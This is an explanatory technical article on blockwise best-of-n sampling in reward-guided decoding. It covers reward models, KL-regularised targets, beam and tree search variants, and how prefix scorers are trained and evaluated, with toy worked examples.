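# Blockwise best-of-n sampling and the choice of block length in reward-guided decoding

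## What is reward-guided decoding, and why judge text a block at a time?

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model's output during generation, without retraining the model. One model generates candidate text, a second scores each candidate for quality, and a selection rule favours higher-scoring candidates. Methods differ mainly in how much text they score at once, from a single token to a whole response. Blockwise best-of-n sampling works between these extremes. It generates several candidate continuations of, say, twenty tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats the process from there until the response ends.

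### The two models

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The decoding program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end marker. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the complete response. The model that proposes the text is called the base model, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

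Suppose a model is answering the prompt "How do I keep a basil plant alive indoors?" and has written "Put the pot" so far. The next token might be "on", which probably leads to "on a sunny windowsill", or "in", which could lead to "in a bright kitchen" or "in the fridge". Ordinary sampling never goes back to change earlier tokens, so if the model samples "in the fridge", every later token has to continue from that text.

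The second model is usually a reward model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the standard recipe. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the reward model until its scores, written r, predict those choices through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 points higher, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 88% of the time. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Reward models usually produce just one score, at the last token of a finished response, which causes problems when scoring a partial response.

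### Higher reward, limited drift

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so optimising hard for reward exploits the model's errors. This leads to over-optimisation, where the score rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Lambert lists signs of this in trained models, including repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. The usual aim is therefore to increase the expected reward while limiting departure from the base model.

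The standard measure of departure is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence). Write p(y) for the probability that the base model gives to response y, and q(y) for the probability of the same response under guidance. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words: draw responses from the guided system, ask how many times likelier each one has become than it was under the base model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A value of zero means that the two systems behave identically. The value becomes large when guidance often produces text that the base model would hardly ever have written. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the reason for wanting it small: a low KL divergence implies that the base model's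 abilities largely survive.

They write the two-part aim as a single quantity to maximise, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a positive number that sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution, the target distribution:

t(y) = p(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The distribution t multiplies each response's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then divides by Z, the sum of these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β · ln Z − β · KL(q ‖ t). It is largest when q equals t, because the first term does not depend on q and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

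To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a rather poor base model can give only three answers to the basil question, and β is 1.

| Response | Base probability | Reward | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put it on a sunny windowsill and water it when the soil feels dry." | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 |
| "Water it every day." | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 |
| "Keep it in the fridge." | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 |

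The average reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, at a KL divergence of 0.32 nats, which leaves 1.03 after subtracting the penalty for drift. A system that always gave the windowsill answer would get the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be 1.61 nats, leaving only 0.39, which is less than the unchanged base model's 0.70. Lowering β reduces the penalty for drift, and at β = 0.5 the windowsill answer gets 80% of the probability.

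With three responses, we can compute Z by hand. But a real model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has around 10^940 possible responses of 200 tokens, so we can't compute the sum or sample from the target directly. Practical methods have to approximate the target with less computation.

### Whole responses or single tokens

The simplest method is best-of-n. The unchanged base model writes n complete responses independently, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which spend extra computation on a query, often use related techniques. Best-of-n doesn't explicitly use β or the target distribution, but it trades reward against drift very well, and its KL divergence from the base model has an upper bound that depends only on n.

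Best-of-n is limited because it can only choose among finished drafts. In the toy case, four drafts include the windowsill answer 59% of the time. If the base model wrote that answer once in a thousand tries, four drafts would include it 0.4% of the time. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, similarly argue that search cannot recover a response that the base model hardly ever produces. They add that picking from a very large number of candidates favours responses that exploit the reward model's errors. A larger n therefore helps only as far as the scorer can be trusted. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise distinguishes between having a correct solution among the samples and selecting it.

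Best-of-n also wastes text. A draft that opens with "Keep it in the fridge" has failed by its fifth word, but the base model still writes another two hundred tokens about which shelf to use and how to wrap the pot. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, measured the waste on one prompt. They drew 1,000 responses from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, and scored each one after 256 tokens and again at the end. Stopping every draft whose score at 256 tokens was below the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the final choice. That figure relies on hindsight, because the winner isn't known until all the drafts are complete. The practical version of this pruning repeatedly drops the lowest-scoring drafts as memory fills up. Ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 graphics processors to reach a reward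 comparable to what the pruned version reached on one. Pruning removes bad drafts, but it never uses a promising opening as the starting point for new attempts.

At the other extreme, guidance acts on every token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, in which the chance of drawing a token z after the text so far is proportional to

p(z) · exp( w · s(text so far + z) )

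Here s is the scorer's rating of the unfinished response with z added, and w sets the strength of the guidance, as 1/β does in the target distribution. The formula has the same shape as the target, but its normalising sum covers only the possible next tokens, so it is easy to compute. After "Put the pot", the scorer would rate "Put the pot on" and "Put the pot in" separately, and the sampling would favour the one with the higher rating, which can prevent a bad continuation before it is generated.

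Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) show in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that this rule is exactly optimal for a token-level version of the objective if s is the value function, meaning the expected final reward when the base model completes the response from that point. The token-level objective is more restrictive than the original one about whole responses, so the result does not show that token-by-token guidance is the best method overall.

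In its usual form, the rule requires the scorer to read the text once for each candidate token, so considering the ten most likely tokens at each of 200 positions takes 2,000 scorer calls, while best-of-4 takes four. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this computation with a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single call. On a summarisation dataset, the average time per generation fell from 19.4 seconds with existing token-by-token methods to 2.99 seconds.

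A faster scorer still has to judge fragments such as "Put the pot in", which is hard because their quality depends on words not yet written. Training a reward model only on complete responses does not ensure that it scores fragments accurately. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model can give a fragment any score and still fit its training comparisons perfectly. In an extreme case, it could score every unfinished response as zero, and the guidance would then have no effect until the last token.

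Lin and Zhang's experiments suggest that this matters more for some tasks than others. They ran both extremes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using ARGS, an early token-by-token method that scores fragments with an ordinary reward model, and best-of-n with 64 drafts. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 44.1% without guidance to 51.4% with ARGS and 52.5% with best-of-64. For helpfulness in conversation, as judged by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARGS raised the average score only from 8.03 to 8.12, while best-of-64 raised it to 8.67. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two methods also differ in how they choose text and how much computation they use.

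### Block length as the dial

Blockwise best-of-n moves between these extremes by changing one setting, the block length B. When B is as long as the whole response, the method is ordinary best-of-n. When B is 1, it samples n next tokens and keeps the one that the scorer rates highest. This is similar to token-by-token guidance, but the formula above reweights probabilities instead of keeping only the top-scoring token. For the basil prompt, a block of six or seven tokens might yield "Put the pot on a sunny windowsill", "Put the pot in the fridge" and "Basil is a popular Italian herb". Each is long enough to show where the response is heading, and the method generates only a few tokens of the two poor ones before discarding them.

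Moving the dial changes three quantities, which are the reward, the KL divergence and the cost.

Choosing block by block can earn a higher reward than choosing among complete drafts, partly because a good block is more likely to turn up than a draft that is good throughout. Suppose a 200-token answer has ten blocks of 20 tokens, and the base model has a 50% chance of writing each block well, regardless of what came before. Only one complete draft in 1,024 is good throughout, on average, so best-of-4 finds one about 0.4% of the time. With four candidates for each block, at least one is good 15 times in 16, and all ten chosen blocks are good about 52% of the time. Both methods generate 800 tokens. These figures assume that the scorer always recognises a good block, which is harder when blocks are shorter. In a study of early stopping for reasoning problems, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early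 Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a correlation between partial and final scores of about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.90 after 64.

The KL divergence tends to grow as blocks get shorter, because shorter blocks mean more selections, and each selection can pull the text further from what the base model would have written. A fair comparison of block lengths at a fixed n therefore has to consider KL divergence as well as reward. When Mudgal and colleagues tested block lengths of up to 32 tokens on helpful and harmless dialogue, shorter blocks generally won fewer comparisons against the base model at the same KL divergence.

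Shorter blocks need more scorer calls for the same n, but they may allow a much smaller n. In a deliberately simple test that used response length as the reward, Mudgal and colleagues got about the same reward and KL divergence from six candidates per block as from fifty complete responses. Users also wait less time for the first words, because the blockwise method can show them after a single block, while best-of-n can't show anything until all the drafts are finished.

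## How does blockwise best-of-n build a response?

Mudgal and colleagues introduced blockwise best-of-n in 2023 as a second way to use a scorer for unfinished responses, alongside token-by-token reweighting. The base model only has to continue a given text, and the decoding program doesn't need its token probabilities.

### One round at a time

Each round starts from the prompt x and the text accepted so far, y, which is empty at first. The base model writes n independent continuations of y, each up to B tokens long. The scorer rates every continuation together with the prompt and the accepted text. The program then appends the highest-scoring continuation to y, discards the others and starts the next round. In symbols, the accepted block is

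z* = argmax s(x, y, zₖ) over k = 1, …, n, with each zₖ drawn independently from p( · | x, y)

where s is the scorer, p is the base model, and argmax picks out the candidate with the highest score. The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
y = empty text
repeat
    sample n blocks of up to B tokens from the base model, given x and y
    score x + y + block for each of the n blocks
    append the highest-scoring block to y
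until y ends with the end marker
```

A candidate that reaches the end marker early is a shorter block. The response ends only when the program accepts a block that contains the end marker.

The basil question from earlier illustrates the procedure, with invented scores, four candidates per round and blocks of up to eight tokens. Each word counts as one token, and so does the end marker.

| Round | Candidate block | Score | Outcome |
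|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the pot on a sunny windowsill and | 1.4 | kept |
| 1 | Put the pot in the fridge overnight and | −0.9 | |
| 1 | Basil is a popular herb in Italian cooking | 0.2 | |
| 1 | Water it every day and keep it warm | 0.6 | |
| 2 | water it when the top soil feels dry. | 2.2 | kept |
| 2 | water it every morning until the soil floods | 0.9 | |
| 2 | forget about it. (end) | 0.6 | |
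| 2 | turn it now and then so it grows | 1.9 | |
| 3 | Pinch off the flowers as they appear. (end) | 3.0 | kept |
| 3 | (end) | 2.5 | |
| 3 | Basil also goes well with tomatoes and mozzarella | 2.2 | |
| 3 | Never let any light reach the leaves or | 1.1 | |

The final response is "Put the pot on a sunny windowsill and water it when the top soil feels dry. Pinch off the flowers as they appear." One candidate in round 2 would have ended the response, but another candidate scored higher. In round 3 the program could have stopped at "dry", but it continued because the advice about flowers scored higher. The base model generated 85 tokens, and the program kept 24 of them and called the scorer 12 times.

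Each score applies to the whole text up to that point, so the method does not add scores across rounds. If the scorer is an exact value function, the score of an unfinished text is the average value of its possible continuations, weighted by how likely the base model is to write them. In the invented example, the four candidates in round 2 average 1.4, the score of the text they continue, though four real samples would match it only on average. Choosing a block at random therefore leaves the expected reward unchanged, and choosing the highest-scoring of several cannot lower it. Since this holds in every round, blockwise best-of-n with an exact value function never has a lower expected reward than the base model. An imperfect scorer does not guarantee this.

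### From single tokens to whole responses

At B = 1, each candidate is a single token, and the candidates are often identical. If the base model gives "pot" a 95% chance after "Put the", all four draws are "pot" 81% of the time, and in those cases the scorer has no effect.

When the draws differ, only the order of their scores affects which one is kept. If two tokens are equally likely and the first scores higher, the program picks the first 94% of the time with four draws, whether its score is higher by 0.01 or by 10. Token-by-token reweighting at strength 1 would pick it 50.2% of the time for a gap of 0.01 and 99.995% of the time for a gap of 10. Keeping the maximum can therefore let a negligible difference in score strongly affect which text is chosen.

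When B is longer than any response the base model generates, every candidate reaches its end marker in the first round, and the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. An ordinary reward model is then enough, because every candidate it scores is complete. At intermediate block lengths, a 200-token response takes ten rounds with B = 20 and four with B = 50. Some rounds mix finished and unfinished candidates, as rounds 2 and 3 did above, so the scorer has to rate both on the same scale. With n = 1, the method samples from the unchanged base model at any block length.

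### A greedy search

Blockwise best-of-n is a greedy search, meaning it picks the block that looks best now and never revisits an earlier choice. Mudgal and colleagues describe it as a tree search with a depth of one, which they kept shallow because running a large model takes a lot of computation. With four candidates at each step, the method generates four blocks to choose one, while looking two blocks ahead would require generating 20.

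Greediness does no harm in some settings. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a toy model in which the base model draws each symbol independently and the reward is the average of the symbols' own rewards. The target distribution then splits into a separate factor for each symbol, so adjusting the symbols one by one gives exactly the same result as adjusting whole sequences. The paper notes that real text meets neither condition.

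*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a case at the other extreme, where greedy selection fails even with an exact value function. In a version with 20 tokens, the base model writes random binary digits. A response that starts with 1 earns about 0.002, whatever follows. A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and otherwise nothing. Ten random digits are all 0 once in 1,024 tries, so starting with 0 has a value of about 0.001, half the value of starting with 1. With four candidates and blocks of up to ten digits, the program accepts a block starting with 1 unless all four start with 0, so 15 times in 16 it loses any chance of earning 1. Drawing responses in proportion to base probability times reward would earn at least 1/3 on average.

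The method fails here because the value function measures the expected reward if the base model finishes the response alone, whereas in blockwise best-of-n the program goes on selecting. With single-token blocks and four candidates, a response that had started with 0 would collect all ten final zeros about 52% of the time, so its expected reward under guidance is hundreds of times higher than its value. The example is contrived, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that greedy search wins in other cases, but it shows that a better scorer can't fix every failure of the method.

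Blockwise best-of-n does not try to sample from the target distribution described earlier, either. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge this and justify it by noting that ordinary best-of-n balances reward and drift well in practice. Other methods aim for the target directly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* replaces the maximum with a weighted draw, which selects a complete response with reward r with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). As n grows, the output approaches the target distribution for that λ, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) works in blocks using sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a set of partial responses and updates their weights with a reward factor after each block. Its target is a distribution over whole responses that does not depend on block length.

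Rohatgi and colleagues propose an algorithm that can also delete text. It moves at random through the tree of partial responses, sometimes adding a block and sometimes removing the last one. They compared it with blockwise best-of-n on completing strings of matched brackets, a standard test problem, using block lengths from 1 to 16 and between 2 and 32 candidates. No setting of blockwise best-of-n matched it on both accuracy and the variety of correct answers. However, its guarantee requires a number of steps that grows at least with the square of the number of blocks, while blockwise best-of-n takes one round per block.

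Because blockwise best-of-n never revises accepted text, the program can show each block while it generates the next. If the n candidates run in parallel, the first words of a 1,000-token essay with B = 20 appear after about a fiftieth of the generation time that best-of-n needs. The text then arrives in bursts of up to 20 tokens.

### Keeping several survivors

Beam search, a much older technique, can be applied to blocks to make the process less greedy: the program keeps several partial responses after each round and extends all of them. Suppose the scorer in the basil example had wrongly given "Put the pot in the fridge overnight and" a score of 1.6. Blockwise best-of-n would have kept only that opening, so every candidate in the next round would have continued a bad answer. If the program had kept two partial responses, the windowsill opening would have remained, ranked second. Its continuation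 about dry soil, at 2.2, could then have outscored the fridge answer in the next round.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls its version chunk-level beam search. The program holds w partial responses and samples m blocks to follow each. It scores all w × m results and keeps the best w, regardless of which partial response they came from. Finished responses continue to compete with unfinished ones. Once all the survivors have ended, the program returns the one with the highest score.

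If the total number of candidates per round stays fixed at n, each of the w survivors gets n/w continuations, and w becomes a second parameter to choose. Joo and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* that with n = 16, keeping one survivor gives blockwise best-of-16, while keeping 16 gives ordinary best-of-16. With 16 survivors, each gets a single continuation, so the program discards nothing until the end, even though it pauses after every block.

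Zhou and colleagues varied w, the number of survivors, with 16 candidates per round and five-token blocks, and found that the best value depended on the task. For writing positive film reviews, one survivor with 16 continuations earned the highest reward. For summarising Reddit posts, eight survivors with two continuations each did best. They suggest that keeping several survivors helps avoid openings that look good early but lead to poor summaries. Film reviews may need fewer survivors because a cheerful tone is easier to judge from a few words.

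The scorer compared two small language models, one tuned on comparisons between better and worse responses and the other its untuned version, and rated a text by how much more likely the tuned model was to write it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions, this guidance raised Llama 3 70B Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, although the small tuned models won only about 10% of such comparisons. It also raised the win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. Outsiders could reach that model only through an online service, which had to reread the whole text at the start of every round, so the blocks were 100 tokens long.

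Those models are now old, but researchers still use the search procedure for comparison. Lin and Zhang ran it in 2026 with an ordinary reward model as the scorer. They kept six partial responses at each step and sampled six continuations of each, in blocks of up to 30 tokens.

### TreeBoN

Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, started with many candidates and used only a few long blocks. Their program divides the maximum response length into equal layers, four by default. For a limit of 384 tokens and 128 candidates, it runs as follows:

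1. The base model writes 128 openings of 96 tokens each.
2. The scorer rates them, and the program keeps the best 32.
3. The base model writes four continuations of each survivor, again 96 tokens long, which brings the number of candidates back to 128.
4. The program repeats the selection and extension until the fourth layer is complete, then returns the response with the highest final reward.

Each layer contains 128 candidates, so the base model writes at most 128 × 384 = 49,152 tokens, the same maximum as ordinary best-of-128. The scorer for partial responses again compares a preference-tuned model with its untuned version and gives early tokens more weight than later ones.

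The main experiments used models based on Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 compared TreeBoN's responses with those of best-of-128 on 100 prompts from each of four datasets, in three runs. The table gives the range of TreeBoN's win rates across the datasets, for scorers built from two tuned models. Each win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

| Maximum length | Block length | Win rate, first tuned model | Win rate, Salesforce's tuned model |
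|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 48 | 61–64% | 61–65% |
| 384 | 96 | 54–62% | 60–65% |
| 576 | 144 | 47–58% | 55–61% |
| 768 | 192 | 47–52% | 55–58% |

The advantage shrinks as responses get longer, and with the first tuned model it disappears by 768 tokens. The number of layers stayed at four, so the blocks grew along with the responses, and the smaller advantage could come from longer responses, longer blocks, or both.

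TreeBoN with eight candidates won 54.5% of comparisons against best-of-128 on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, while using about 6% of the computation. That win rate is less than two standard errors from a tie. The same version won 56.4% against best-of-8, so going from 8 to 128 drafts seems to have improved ordinary best-of-n very little, as judged by GPT-4, which makes best-of-128 a weaker baseline than its computation suggests.

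The scorer mattered as much as the tree. When Qiu and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to select partial responses, the win rate on AlpacaFarm fell to between 51% and 53% at every length, close to a tie. They also tried ordinary best-of-n, using the new scorer to choose among finished drafts. At 384 tokens this won 52%, compared with 62% for the full method, so the tree added about 10 percentage points. At 576 and 768 tokens the tree added nothing measurable.

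On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the better method depended on the length limit. With a process reward model as the scorer and a limit of 192 tokens, TreeBoN solved 51.0% of the problems and best-of-128 solved 43.7%. With 384 tokens, enough for most solutions to finish, TreeBoN solved 95.7% and best-of-128 solved 97.3%.

None of these experiments kept only one survivor. The closest comparison reduced the number of continuations from four to two, which doubled the number of survivors from 32 to 64. The win rate on AlpacaFarm at 384 tokens fell from 62.2% to 60.4%, a difference well within the sampling error.

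### What extra survivors buy and what they cost

Extra survivors mainly protect against scoring errors. In a mathematics problem, some partial solutions can still lead to the right answer and others can't. With one survivor, the response fails if a single candidate that can't outscores all those that can. With w survivors, as Joo and Klabjan note, w such candidates must outscore them in the same round. That makes failure less likely, but the protection is weaker when scoring errors are correlated. A scorer that overrates one flawed argument will probably overrate a paraphrase of it, so both can survive.

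*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) measures how much keeping several candidates reduces the risk of discarding every correct path. It studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in repeated passes, so its figures may not apply directly to models that write from left to right. In an analysis of stored partial answers, keeping only the top candidate at the last stored stage discarded every partial answer that led to a correct one in 20% of cases, while keeping four reduced this to 6%. At the first stored stage, keeping one candidate discarded them all 46% of the time. In live runs, keeping two candidates instead of one raised accuracy by 4.5 points to 69.7%, but choosing among eight complete answers still scored 5.4 points higher.

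Even with many survivors, beam search can preserve fewer correct solutions than independent sampling would. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared beam search with drawing the same number of complete solutions independently, counting the problems for which at least one solution was correct. Beam search did better with few solutions and worse with many, especially on hard or unfamiliar problems. In the binary-digit example, a beam search that considers every possible next digit would still fail with 512 survivors, because openings starting with 1 would fill every place.

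Keeping w survivors instead of one takes w times as many generated tokens and scorer calls if each survivor gets as many continuations as the single one did. If the total stays at 16 candidates, going from one survivor to four leaves each with four continuations instead of 16, so the program searches less thoroughly for a good next block after any one of them. In both cases, streaming is delayed because the program can safely show only the opening that all its survivors share. While one begins with the windowsill and another with daily watering, it can't safely show any text.

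## Can a scorer judge an unfinished response?

Keeping extra survivors limits the damage from scoring errors but doesn't make the scores more accurate. Almost every decision in blockwise best-of-n depends on a score for unfinished text. With 20-token blocks, the program chooses the opening after about fifteen words, when the main point may not have appeared yet. Shorter blocks force earlier decisions between candidates that differ less, so the scorer's accuracy limits how short a block can usefully be.

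### What a partial score should predict

The usual standard for a partial score is the value function, the expected final reward if the base model completes the text:

V(x, y) = E[ r(x, y + z) ], with z drawn from p( · | x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the text so far, z is a completion sampled from the base model, and r is the reward of the finished response. The value of a finished response is its reward.

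An opening can read well and still have a low value. The table shows two ways to begin the basil answer, with invented numbers. The second column is the score an ordinary reward model might give the fragment alone.

| Opening | Score as it stands | How the base model continues | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Basil is a wonderful herb and so easy to keep" | 1.2 | 70% general encouragement (reward 0.5), 30% practical advice (reward 2) | 0.95 |
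| "Which way does your window face? If it" | 0.3 | 80% advice suited to the light (reward 2.5), 20% a muddled list (reward 0) | 2.00 |

The question sets up specific advice even though it looks evasive, while the cheerful opening sounds more helpful but usually leads to more cheerfulness. A program that kept the higher-scoring fragment would lose about one point of expected reward.

One could estimate the value directly by having the base model complete each candidate several times and averaging the rewards, but this takes a lot of computation. With four candidates and 180 tokens still to come, eight completions each would take 5,760 tokens in one round, while ordinary best-of-4 needs only 800 tokens for a whole 200-token answer. Researchers therefore train a scorer to predict the average, or use an existing reward model and hope that its scores for fragments are close enough.

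### Why short blocks need an accurate scorer

A toy calculation shows how scoring errors reduce the benefit of short blocks. Suppose each of 200 tokens contributes independently and equally to the final reward, and the rewards of the base model's complete responses have a standard deviation of 1. Competing 20-token blocks then differ in value with a standard deviation of 0.32, and competing 5-token blocks with one of 0.16. Suppose also that the scorer adds an independent random error to every rating, and that all these quantities follow normal distributions. With four candidates per round, the total rise in expected reward over the base model is

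gain = 1.03 / √( B/200 + e² )

where B is the block length, e is the standard deviation of the scorer's error, and 1.03 is the average of the highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Block length | Gain with a perfect scorer | Gain with error 0.3 | Gain with error 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (ordinary best-of-4) | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 3.26 | 2.36 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 6.51 | 3.04 | 1.02 |

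Going from 20-token to 5-token blocks quadruples the number of scorer calls. This doubles the gain if the scorer is perfect, but adds only 4% if the scorer's error is 1. A scorer may also be more accurate on complete responses than on partial ones. If its error is 0.3 for complete responses and 1 for partial ones, ordinary best-of-4 gains 0.99, while the blockwise method with 20-token blocks gains 0.98 and makes ten times as many scorer calls.

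Independent scoring errors do less harm than a consistent bias because they partly cancel out over many rounds. A scorer that always overrates enthusiasm, for example, would push the text toward enthusiasm in every round.

### Two ways to train a prefix scorer

A prefix scorer learns to predict the final reward from unfinished text. An early example is *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), which fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a very small language model, on texts rated for a desired attribute. Training penalised the squared difference between the model's prediction after each token and the rating of the whole text.

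Mudgal and colleagues trained two prefix scorers to match the value function. They named one of them CD-FUDGE, where CD stands for controlled decoding and FUDGE is an earlier method for steering text. The base model writes a complete response y, the reward model scores it, and every prefix of that response gets the same target:

CD-FUDGE loss = ½ · Σₜ ( V(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y) )²

The sum runs over all positions t in the response, and V is now the scorer's prediction. A single target can be far from the true value. If a response that starts with "Put the pot" ends with the pot in the fridge, the target for those three words might be −1, and in the next sample it might be 2. But squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average target, so over many samples the prediction moves towards the expected reward. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, this training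 converges to a stationary point of the loss that uses the true values. The proof requires the base model to generate the training responses.

The other scorer, CD-Q, learns from its own predictions one token ahead. Its target is the average predicted value of the possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

CD-Q loss = ½ · Σₜ ( V(x, y₁…yₜ) − vₜ )²

vₜ = Σ p(z | x, y₁…yₜ) · V(x, y₁…yₜ + z), summed over all next tokens z

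At the end marker, vₜ is the actual reward. Suppose the base model continues "Put the pot" with "on" 70% of the time and "in" 30%, and the scorer currently gives those continuations 1.6 and −0.2. The target for "Put the pot" is 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 1.06. Training holds this target fixed and adjusts only the scorer's prediction for "Put the pot".

The CD-Q target doesn't depend on which token a single sample contains, so it varies less. It also allows training on responses that the base model didn't write. But training needs the base model's token probabilities at every position. The targets are also unreliable early in training, because they come from an untrained scorer and the real reward enters only at the end of each response.

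Both scorers learn values for one particular base model. Rashid and colleagues object that changing the base model would mean training the scorer again. Mudgal and colleagues tested whether retraining is necessary by training CD-Q for PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and using it to guide larger PaLM 2 models. Without retraining, CD-Q performed about as well as best-of-n on response length and on helpful and harmless dialogue. The models belong to the same family, so this is weak evidence about a base model that continues text very differently.

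### How accurate were they?

Mudgal and colleagues tested their scorers on 1,500 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. In each pair, people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful response, and the researchers counted how often the scorer gave that response the higher score.

| Scorer | Accuracy on test pairs | Accuracy on training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| CD-Q | 0.631 | 0.624 |
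| CD-FUDGE | 0.629 | 0.632 |
| Full reward model | 0.709 | 0.804 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The sampling error of each test figure is about 0.012, which can explain the difference between the two prefix scorers, but their gap to the reward model is too large to be explained by sampling error. The test used only complete responses, on which an ideal prefix scorer would match the reward model exactly. The prefix scorers therefore lost accuracy even on finished text, and the test didn't measure how much worse they are on fragments. Mudgal and colleagues call the test a sanity check, which a usable scorer should pass, though passing doesn't prove that the scorer is reliable. They suggest that noisy training data caused the loss and that better training methods could reduce it.

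Their length experiment shows a clearer difference between the two scorers. The reward was the logarithm of the response's length divided by 1,024 tokens, so the correct score was not in doubt. Both scorers worked well for token-by-token guidance, but in blockwise selection CD-Q matched best-of-n at the same KL divergence, while CD-FUDGE fell well short. To find out why, Mudgal and colleagues used both scorers to predict the lengths of finished responses. CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier, and the researchers suspect that this explains its weak blockwise results.

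The explanation is plausible because picking the maximum favours candidates whose scores are too high by chance. If four candidates have equal values and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's score exceeds its value by 0.51 on average. With 16 candidates, the excess is 0.88. Token-by-token reweighting is less sensitive to scoring errors, since a small error changes the probabilities only slightly. In the dialogue experiment, the two scorers had almost the same accuracy. Both substantially improved blockwise results, but neither matched best-of-n.

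### Is the average the right thing to predict?

Even a perfect prediction of the average reward can be the wrong score. Consider the target distribution from the first section, which multiplies each response's base probability by exp(r/β). Adding up the target probabilities of all the responses that begin with y shows how much probability the opening itself should get:

t(y) = p(y) · E[ exp(r/β) ] / Z

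The expectation again runs over the base model's completions. To write this in the form p(y) · exp(score/β), the score has to be

S(y) = β · ln E[ exp(r/β) ]

This quantity, often called the soft value, gives extra weight to the best endings. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1. At β = 1, the safe opening's soft value is also 1, but the risky opening's is ln((e⁰ + e²)/2) ≈ 1.43. If the base model is equally likely to write either opening, the target distribution gives the risky one 61% of the probability. A scorer that predicts the average reward would give each opening 50%.

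When rewards don't vary much, the soft value is roughly the average plus the variance divided by 2β. The difference therefore shrinks as β grows. At β = 5, the risky opening has a soft value of 1.10.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact expression for its own blockwise method, which accepts or rejects one block at a time and aims to sample from the target distribution. The paper then replaces the average of exp(r/β) with exp(V/β). This is correct if V is the soft value, but the paper defines V as the expected reward, so its formula underrates openings whose final reward is uncertain. The expected reward is still the right score for the token-level objective from the first section.

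Blockwise best-of-n isn't designed to sample from the target distribution, but the plain average can also be a misleading score for it. As the binary-digit example in the previous section showed, the value function doesn't account for the selection still to come. Suppose one more block decides the reward in the example of the safe and risky openings. With four candidates for that block, the risky opening reaches a reward of 2 unless all four turn out badly, so its expected reward under selection is 1.875, compared with 1 for the safe opening.

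CD-FUDGE and CD-Q both learn the expected reward when the base model finishes the response without further selection. A scorer could instead learn the expected reward under continued selection if it were trained on responses generated by blockwise best-of-n. Generating those responses would require sampling about n times as much text, and the scorer's predictions would hold only for the block length and number of candidates used in training.

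Rashid and colleagues (2025) use a small counterexample to argue against the value function altogether. One opening leads half the time to the best possible response, with a reward of 6, and half the time to a terrible one, with a reward of −6. Another opening always leads to a reward of 4. The table compares four ways of scoring the two openings. The third row assumes that one more block, chosen from four candidates, completes the response.

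| Way of scoring | Opening that leads to 6 or −6 | Opening that leads to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (value function) | 0 | 4 |
| Soft value at β = 1 | 5.31 | 4 |
| Expected reward after choosing from four | 5.25 | 4 |
| Reward of the best possible ending | 6 | 4 |

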